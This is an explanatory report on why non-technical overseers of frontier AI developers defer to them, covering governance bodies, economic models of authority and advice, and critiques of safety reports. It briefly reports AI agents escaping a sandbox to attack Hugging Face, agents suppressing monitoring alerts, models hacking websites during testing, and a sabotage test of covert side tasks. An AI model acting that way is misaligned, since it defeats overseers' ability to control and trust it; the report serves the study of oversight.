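# Why AI overseers without technical expertise defer to developers, and how to reduce it

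## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what they have to judge

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models with general abilities at or near the best of their time. Their executives and researchers are the first to decide how dangerous a new model is and what to do about it. A much smaller number of people, whom this report calls overseers, are responsible for checking those decisions from outside management. They are company directors, trustees, members of ethics councils and government testers.

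Many overseers have never trained or tested a frontier model. They include a former central banker, a retired general and the head of a drug company, and they depend on the developer to tell them what the risks are, which tests matter and what the results mean. An overseer defers when they adopt the developer's conclusion without being able to test the reasons for it. Deference can be sensible, as when a patient takes a surgeon's advice, but it shifts power. The overseer keeps formal authority (the right to decide under a law, charter or contract), while real authority (effective control over the decision) tends to go to whoever has the relevant knowledge.

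### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it on paper. The business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. Directors of such a company must weigh the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

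The committee began with little power and little independence from management. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its task was to make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five members were senior staff, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, so six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safeguards they were to review. Altman left the committee in September, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024).

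The committee owes much of its present standing to two agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police the use of charitable assets in their states. OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure that would let it raise capital more easily, and the attorneys general could have obstructed it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he secured concessions that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, adds that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the committee, sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe the for-profit board's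 meetings. He told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had.

The strength of those powers is less clear. O'Brien writes that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe, but Kolter says only that members can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", not that they can order them. Kolter declined to say whether the committee has ever held back a release, so outsiders cannot use its record to determine how much power it has. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or could turn out to be words on paper.

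In November 2025 the committee had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and said the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that, a day after joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This is some evidence that a member can publicly disagree with the company.

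The attorneys general can still take enforcement action. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the for-profit company, so the committee's parent body is now a defendant. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on this allegation, and OpenAI disputes it. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman says OpenAI has shared information constructively and will continue to do so.

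### Anthropic's trust and its board committee

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the company then added a trust with a special class of shares. Anthropic explained that year that public benefit status allows directors to consider the public's interests, but the public cannot hold them to it because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company therefore created a stockholder with no money at stake.

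That stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October for its initial public offering, the trust can generally use its Class T stock to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A separate share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

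According to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026, the trust directly fills three of the seven board seats, and other shareholders, led by the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the report expects the founders to control, must consent to the appointment and to any removal. In a serious dispute, the trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three directors, one short of a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in the report that trustees who disagree with the board cannot take its everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of its members.

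The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has a say in who makes the company's decisions, but no vote on whether to release a given model. Anthropic intended this. In its 2023 statement, it expected the trustees to leave daily business alone and focus on long-term matters, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

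The trust could also lose its powers. Under "failsafe" provisions in the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders hold so many votes that these provisions matter more than they would in a company with many small shareholders.

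Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Later trustees include Ben Bernanke and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic described as a veteran of three presidential administrations.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which is separate from the trust. In October 2026 the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. As members of a board committee, they are closer to decisions about particular models than the trustees are, but under Delaware law their powers depend on what the board delegates to them.

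### Government testers and ethics councils

Governments also test frontier models. The UK does this through its AI Security Institute, and the US through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began without legal power to demand a model or stop its release, and have tested what developers agreed to give them. A developer that cooperates gets a free, skilled check on its work, but can in principle stop cooperating if it finds the results inconvenient.

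The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission, working through its AI Office, to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. On paper they go well beyond what the British or American testers started with, but how well the Commission can evaluate a model depends on the people who carry out the evaluation.

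Ethics councils are among the weakest of these overseers. A company invites outside specialists to advise it, decides what to show them, and can ignore their advice or dissolve the council whenever it likes. Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees protested about its membership.

### How a developer trains and tests a model

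A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for any input. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely.

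The developer then post-trains the model, turning it from a predictor of text into something that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Post-training starts with worked examples and moves on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes highly graded behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, a program or another model. If it gives a high grade to an attempt that only looks successful, training will strengthen that behaviour too.

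Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, because nobody specifies its abilities in advance. The findings can go out of date as training continues, so developers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others check whether the safeguards work, or how the model behaves when it has a chance to disobey. The developer then describes the risks and the evidence in a safety report, a term that covers both the "system cards" published with new models and longer risk reports.

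OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release). During research, the main protection is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. During internal deployment, OpenAI relies on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and on close monitoring of its behaviour. It adds protection against large-scale misuse at release. An overseer whose power starts at release therefore misses the first two stages.

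Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. Testers can give the model better instructions, software tools, more time or more attempts. They can also train it further on similar tasks, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests, since a model that refuses questions about pathogens will score low even if it could answer them.

The effect can be very large. If a model has a 5% chance of completing each of a set of dangerous tasks, a tester who allows one attempt at each will report a success rate of about 5%. A tester who allows fifty independent attempts and counts any success will report about 92%, because the chance of failing all fifty is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or roughly 8%. Both figures are correct, and which is the better guide depends on whether an attacker can keep trying or gets only one chance. A low score in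 a safety report can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testing was weak, and an overseer can't tell which from the score alone.

### The decisions that reach an overseer

Overseers repeatedly have to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Kolter gave O'Brien the examples of a model that makes malicious users much more capable of designing biological weapons or of carrying out cyberattacks. The developer has usually set the threshold, chosen the test and decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and each of those choices can change the answer.

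Overseers also have to judge whether safeguards hold. Kolter's concerns include theft of a model's weights and the risk that an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, encounters malicious text and accidentally leaks data. Safeguards may hold in one version of a model but not in another. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments and training. If that is right, an overseer who has checked the public model's safeguards has learned little about the version running inside the laboratory. Monitoring can also fail. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report from October 2026 that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

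The hardest decision is probably whether a training run may continue. A pause sets the developer back against its competitors, the evidence is incomplete because the model is still changing, and the staff who understand the run best want to finish it. Overseers' formal powers are also least clear for this decision. Kolter and O'Brien both describe the OpenAI committee's authority in terms of releases, and Anthropic's trust acts by choosing directors.

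### Expertise, information, independence and authority

An overseer can lack any of four things: expertise, information, independence or authority. Expertise is the ability to judge a technical claim on its merits, for instance to see that a test allowed too few attempts. Information is access to the facts behind the claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* illustrates full access: OpenAI promised outside assessors checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. Independence means that the developer has no hold over the overseer's appointment, income or career and, more loosely, that the overseer does not share all of the developer's assumptions. Authority is the right to make a decision that the developer must follow.

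A distinguished appointment or a stronger charter may not deal with all four, though people often confuse them and hope it will. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's committee was chaired by a professor of machine learning, and the chief executive had left it almost two years earlier. It had at least some power over releases, and its members came from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, as Bonta's complaint relates it, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The committee could hardly have known what management did not. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. More professors on the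 committee would not have helped with that, but better monitoring and a duty to pass its alerts on to the committee might have.

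## Deciding when to rely on the developer's judgment

An overseer who cannot test a developer's reasons still has to decide whether to act on the developer's conclusion. Distrusting everything would often mean rejecting good advice, because the developer usually knows its own model better than anyone else, and a disaster would hurt the developer too. Deference stops being reasonable when the developer recommends dangerous models too often. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm would come from approving a dangerous model and how much from rejecting a safe one.

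### When following the advice costs least

In a hypothetical example, one model in ten is unsafe, approving an unsafe model causes 100 units of harm, and blocking a safe one causes 5. The developer recommends every safe model for release. It also recommends a share q of the unsafe ones, either because it missed the danger in testing or because it wants to release them anyway.

An overseer who blocks every model loses 5 on each safe model, and nine in ten are safe, so the average loss is 4.5 per model. An overseer who approves every model loses 100 on each unsafe model, an average of 10. If the overseer follows the developer's advice, every safe model goes ahead, and the only losses come from unsafe models that the developer recommended. If q is the fraction of unsafe models the developer recommends, the average loss is 0.1 × q × 100, or 10q. Following the advice therefore beats blocking everything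 if q is below 0.45.

This standard is lenient. The developer could recommend four in ten of its unsafe models, and an overseer with no other source of advice would still do best to follow it. But the leniency depends on the assumed losses. If the loss from approving an unsafe model is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 0.045, and deference is reasonable only if the developer catches more than 95% of its unsafe models. People who disagree about how bad an AI accident could be will therefore disagree about when to defer, even if they trust the developer equally.

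At q = 0.2, with the original costs, an overseer who defers loses 2 on average. But a real overseer does not know q. To estimate it directly, they would have to know which of the recommended models were unsafe, and they lack the skill to tell. They can still learn something about q indirectly, first by considering the developer's interests.

### How the right to decide separates from control

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* how someone can hold the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. Their theory has a superior and a subordinate, such as a board of directors and its management. Here, the superior can stand for the overseer and the subordinate for the developer. The two must choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that neither would pick a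 project blindly. Each can put effort into finding out which are good.

The overseer learns the facts with probability E and the developer with probability e. The overseer gains B from their own favourite project, and the developer gains b from its own. The number α measures how far the developer's choice suits the overseer: if the developer's favourite goes ahead, the overseer gets αB on average. The number β does the same in the other direction. Both are above 0 and at most 1. The payoffs are:

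Overseer: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Developer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

The last term in each line is the burden of finding out the facts, which rises more and more steeply with effort. The rest of the overseer's line covers the case where the overseer knows the facts and takes the best project, and the case where only the developer knows them and the overseer accepts the developer's proposal. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. If the overseer has a 10% chance of learning the facts and the developer a 90% chance, the overseer makes the real choice in 10% of cases and the developer in 81%, although the overseer has the formal right to decide in all of them.

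Each side keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = gP′(E)

(1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The left side of the first condition is the overseer's benefit from a slightly better chance of knowing the facts. It is small when the developer is well informed and wants much the same thing as the overseer. With e at 0.9, the benefit is 0.19B if α is 0.9, but 0.73B if α is 0.3. An overseer should therefore put far more effort into decisions where the developer's interests differ from the public's, such as whether to pause a training run while competitors continue.

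The theory's best-known result comes from the second condition: closer checking reduces the developer's initiative. As E rises, the developer benefits less from investigating, because an informed overseer may overrule it. The overseer can therefore end up with better control over worse proposals. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior may gain from being too busy to check everything.

A developer could cite this result against almost any oversight, but Aghion and Tirole point out that it applies only when the subordinate is searching for something new. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. An overseer can therefore check strictly whether the developer ran the tests it promised. Strict oversight could discourage voluntary research into unknown dangers, because researchers have less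 reason to look if they expect every discovery to stop their own project.

The theory also assumes that the developer's favourite project leaves the overseer better off than doing nothing, which may be false for a dangerous model. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that a superior who knows nothing can still withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not harmful. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other side can verify once they receive it. For a director without technical training, a dated log showing that a test took place is fairly hard information, while an engineer's opinion that the test was good enough is soft.

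Urgency also shifts control to the developer. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the superior is to approve it after a cursory look. They remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate who expects the superior to dislike a proposal may hold it back until little time is left. A request that arrives the night before a launch therefore deserves extra suspicion. Adding overseers may not solve this, because people who share the benefits of checking may each leave the work to the others.

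### What an interested adviser leaves out

A developer that proposes a release also describes its risk, and can slant that description. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. It shows that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

A simple case of their theory shows why. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each side dislikes overreaction as much as underreaction. The developer wants the overseer to react as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is. The overseer cannot trust an exact figure from the developer, who would gain by understating the risk.

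Two broad labels can still work. The developer calls any risk below 0.7 "low" and any risk above it "high", and the overseer reacts to the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a true risk of 0.7, the developer would like a reaction of 0.6, halfway between the two. It prefers the "low" reaction when the true risk is below 0.7 and the "high" one when it is above, so it has no reason to use the wrong label. But "low" now covers seven-tenths of all possible risks. If the developer wanted a reaction 0.25 below the true risk, the boundary would move to 1 and its label would carry no information.

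Crawford and Sobel find more generally that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences converge. In this theory, an overseer who understands the developer's interests ends up poorly informed rather than deceived, and can improve the situation by asking for claims they can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with theories in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. In such cases, a sceptical overseer can treat any missing information as bad news, which gives a developer with good results a reason to show them.

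Management may still resist. Adams and Ferreira (2007) note in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that a board both advises and monitors its chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the board what it needs to interfere. Independent boards monitor more intensively, so a chief executive may tell them less. They conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

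The conclusion is about shareholders' returns and applies poorly to safety. An overseer who gets information by promising to be lenient may learn of more dangers but stop fewer of them. The paper's other solution, which some European countries use, is to assign advice and monitoring to separate boards. A chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers, but the monitors may never learn what the advisers heard. A right to see records, which does not depend on management's goodwill, avoids both problems.

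Such a right only helps if the overseer knows what to ask for. In their 2005 working paper, Adams and Ferreira consider whether a board could simply punish a chief executive for withholding information, but they argue that directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what information they need. An overseer who has never heard of checkpoints will not ask why a safety report covers only the last one, so a lack of expertise can cause a lack of information.

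### How a novice can choose between experts

Overseers who cannot judge a technical claim can try to judge the expert making it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has no opinion they can rely on and hears two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of each one's expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

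Much of an expert's argument consists of claims a novice cannot check, which Goldman calls esoteric statements. The novice can still watch how two experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. This method also requires two experts, and an overseer in a board meeting often hears only the developer's. Inviting a critic lets even a director who follows little of the science compare how the two sides answer objections.

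A novice can find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which could explain some of the gap. But the gap is large enough that an overseer should still ask who paid for a test and who decided whether to publish the results.

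Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day next century, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A novice can collect such cases and learn who tends to be right. Some AI failures are just as easy to check. For example, after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, people could see that OpenAI's sandboxing had failed without understanding how sandboxes work.

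A clean record is much weaker evidence than a failure. In the earlier example, if q is 0.2, ten recommended models will all be safe about 80% of the time. If q is 0.45, the point at which deference stops being worthwhile, that will still happen about 61% of the time. Even a developer that recommended every unsafe model would get through ten recommendations without an accident about 35% of the time. These figures also assume that any danger would be apparent by the time the overseer looked. Frequent small predictions, such as a developer's forecast of what the next test will find, are more useful because an overseer can soon compile a record of them.

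Not everyone thinks novices can solve this problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving it up. That is harder for a director than for a philosopher, because the director still has to vote.

### When a second opinion helps

Asking a second expert can make outcomes worse. In the earlier example of a developer with q at 0.2, suppose a reviewer examines every model the developer recommends and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. If the overseer blocks every model the reviewer objects to, the false alarms reduce the expected value by 0.9 × 0.05 × 5, or 0.225 per model.

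| What the overseer does | Loss from unsafe models approved | Loss from safe models blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Follows the developer alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds a reviewer who stops half of the missed cases | 1 | 0.225 | 1.225 |
| Adds a reviewer who stops a tenth of them | 1.8 | 0.225 | 2.025 |
| Adds a reviewer who objects to 5% of models, safe or not | 1.9 | 0.225 | 2.125 |

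The reviewer who stops half of the missed cases is well worth having. The one who stops a tenth does slightly more harm than good, even before counting their fee. A reviewer breaks even by stopping about 11% of the missed cases. If the developer were more careful and q were only 0.05, a reviewer with the same rate of false alarms would have to stop 45% of them to break even. An overseer should therefore expect more from a reviewer hired to check a more careful developer.

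A reviewer's value depends on how many unsafe models they catch that the developer missed, and their general competence may be a poor predictor of that. A reviewer who is good at spotting unsafe models may use the same tests as the developer, and will then miss the same ones. A mistake that the reviewer and developer share because they use the same data, methods or assumptions is called a correlated error. It is hard for an overseer to notice because the two experts will agree with each other.

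Goldman explains why in terms of probability. When a reviewer agrees with the developer that a model is safe, the agreement is additional evidence only if the reviewer was more likely to agree about a safe model than about an unsafe one. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases a non-discriminating reflector, and the last reviewer in the table is one. In the example, a model that the developer recommends has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe. That reviewer's approval doesn't change that chance, while approval from the reviewer who stops half of the missed cases reduces it to about 1.2%.

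Goldman uses this argument to deny that a novice should just count the experts on each side. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. They disagree about how much a follower's opinion can add to the leader's. Without settling this, an overseer can ask what a particular reviewer would have done differently if the model were unsafe and the developer had missed it.

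Goldman describes two good answers. The reviewer may have reached the conclusion independently, for instance by running a different experiment. Such independent checks are much of the reason to use outside assessors. Or the reviewer may have started from the developer's reasons, looked for objections the developer hadn't considered, and found none of them sound. A reviewer who has only read the safety report and found it convincing has done neither.

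### What OpenAI's board was told before November 2023

The best-known complaint about an AI developer's candour comes from Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned as chief executive within days. Toner expanded on this in a May 2024 podcast, where she claimed that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024).

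Toner gave several examples, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. On several occasions, he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors had almost no way of telling whether those processes worked or needed to change.

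Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board after Altman's return, replied for OpenAI. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter, and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. His reply addressed why the directors dismissed Altman, but not whether the information they had received about safety processes was accurate.

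In 2024, outsiders had little evidence to settle that. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review, found no details of the inaccurate statements about safety processes and no evidence for them beyond her word. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner repeated under oath that the directors had learned of ChatGPT through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified at the trial, to concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

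McCauley's testimony supports Toner's, but the two sat on the same board and may have formed their views together. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, saw the company from the inside. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her evidence is about what Altman told her, not what he told the directors, and Musk, who runs a competing AI company, had his own reasons for making it public. Still, her testimony makes Toner's claim about safety processes more believable than it was on Toner's word alone.

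If Toner is right, most of what her board lacked was information. Directors don't need to understand neural networks to understand that the company is about to launch a product or that its chief executive owns an investment fund. The board also had technical knowledge, since Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was a member. Murati's testimony suggests the same, since a chief technology officer can be told something false about what the lawyers had approved as easily as a layperson can. A technical director might have asked sharper questions, but would have depended just as much on truthful answers.

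The episode partly fits Adams and Ferreira's theory that an executive who expects directors to interfere has a reason to tell them less. But the chief executive in their theory only withholds information, whereas Toner also alleges false statements, and a more accommodating board might not have heard the truth. Part of the episode may also have a more ordinary explanation, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and management may not have thought a preview needed the board's attention.

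Expertise matters more for the complaint about safety processes. Even with an accurate description of each process, the directors would have had to judge whether it could catch a dangerous model. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reports that Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", so specialists might have struggled with that judgement too. Checking whether a review took place at all is simpler, because a director without technical training can ask for the signed record of every safety review and notice which ones are missing. According to Toner, her board could not count on learning even whether a review had taken place.

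## Finding the judgments inside a developer's safety report

Even an overseer with a full set of records will usually start from the developer's summary of them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic described the danger that its models could automate research as "very low". To reach that summary, its staff had to choose which threats to consider, which tests to run, how hard to push the model, how to count doubtful results, where to set the threshold and what to leave out. An overseer can ask about all of these choices without knowing how to train a model.

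### How a test result becomes a risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates only four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones. Anthropic's next report, published in August, still did not include cyberattacks among the main threats, which thezvi (2026) found odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By then, Anthropic's models had hacked three real websites during testing that accidentally gave them internet access.

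A developer can also overlook part of a danger that is on its list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, for eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not considered these platforms, so it went back and raised the February rating from very low to low. An overseer with no knowledge of biology could have looked for this gap by asking who was able to use the models with the safeguards off.

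The choice of tests matters because a test for a dangerous ability is most useful when the model fails it. If the model fails after testers have tried hard to make it succeed, the developer can rule the ability out, at least for now, but if it succeeds, the developer needs a harder test. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. It scored 0.613 on another set, where Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.6 could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

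A low score on a capability test depends partly on how well the developer drew out the model's abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives an example in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One test measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a hidden place to write out its reasoning and described the score as roughly an upper limit, but METR expected further training to raise it. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. Someone who saw only that score could not have known about the flaws.

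Many results are hard to classify as successes or failures. A model may reach the right answer by breaking the rules, or an employee may misread a survey question. Someone has to decide how to count these cases, and for one OpenAI model in June 2026 that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

Someone also has to choose each threshold. The person who designed the test set the 0.6 mark by judgment. When Opus 4.6 passed it, Anthropic relied on other evidence and still rated the risk very low. In August the company reworded a different threshold, for help with new chemical or biological weapons. It had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

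Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold, since one that harmless models cross is a poor guide to danger. thezvi expects developers to change or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, but would rather they kept to it, because that is the purpose of a commitment. An overseer can at least insist on seeing the old and new wording side by side, with the model's results under each.

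Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold things. METR checked five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report and thought that revealing them would hurt the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. The August report is harder to judge because Anthropic withheld an entire incident. The company had asked a Claude model to review the draft, and the resulting review listed this incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and included a suggestion to publish a less detailed account of it. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but this one had access to internal messages and documents that outside readers could not see.

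The wording of the final risk rating is also a judgment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from very low to low in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff had disagreed about the change. These ratings have no strict definition, as thezvi points out.

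| Judgment | What an overseer can ask | An answer that should worry them |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats to consider | Who can use the model with its safeguards off? What has already gone wrong that is not on this list? | Nobody has checked, or the incidents "do not fit the definition" |
| Which tests to run | Which of these tests could still have changed your conclusion? | None of them, or only a survey of the developer's own staff |
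| How hard to elicit | What did you do to raise this score, and what did you decide not to try? | Testers used the model as a customer would, but the report treats the score as an upper limit |
| How to score doubtful cases | How many results did someone have to interpret? What happens if they all go the other way? | The conclusion changes, or nobody has worked it out |
| Where to set the threshold | Who chose it, and when? What did you do the last time a model crossed it? | The developer changed it after seeing the results |
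| What to leave out | Which colleagues objected to this draft, and what did they want to add? | Nobody objected, or nobody kept a record |
| How to word the rating | What probability does "very low" stand for? | The people who agreed on the words give very different numbers |

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic worries that AI able to do most research could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If such models also had dangerous goals, people could lose control of them. The company's argument that Opus 4.6 did not yet pose this danger goes roughly like this:

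1. The danger arises when a model can fully automate research in an important field.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early sign of what models will do in other fields.
3. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic.
4. It therefore cannot fully automate research in any important field, and the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

A reader can notice some loose wording even without the evidence. Anthropic first writes that the model's limits are enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", then two pages later that the risk is "very low" because of the same limits.

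The third step rested mainly on a staff survey, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi was alarmed by this but agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing level of safeguards.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months, improved tools and supporting software could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. According to the company, none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. But their median estimate of how much the model had increased their productivity was 100%, meaning a typical respondent felt they were getting twice as much done.

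### What METR found wrong with it

One of the more serious objections in METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was to the answers that staff could choose from. The lowest was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought there was none. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

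METR treated the small number of respondents as a minor problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model could soon replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). More respondents would reduce that chance, but even a thousand people answering "below 50%" would leave the size of the risk almost as unclear.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff learned from its title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the most important question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

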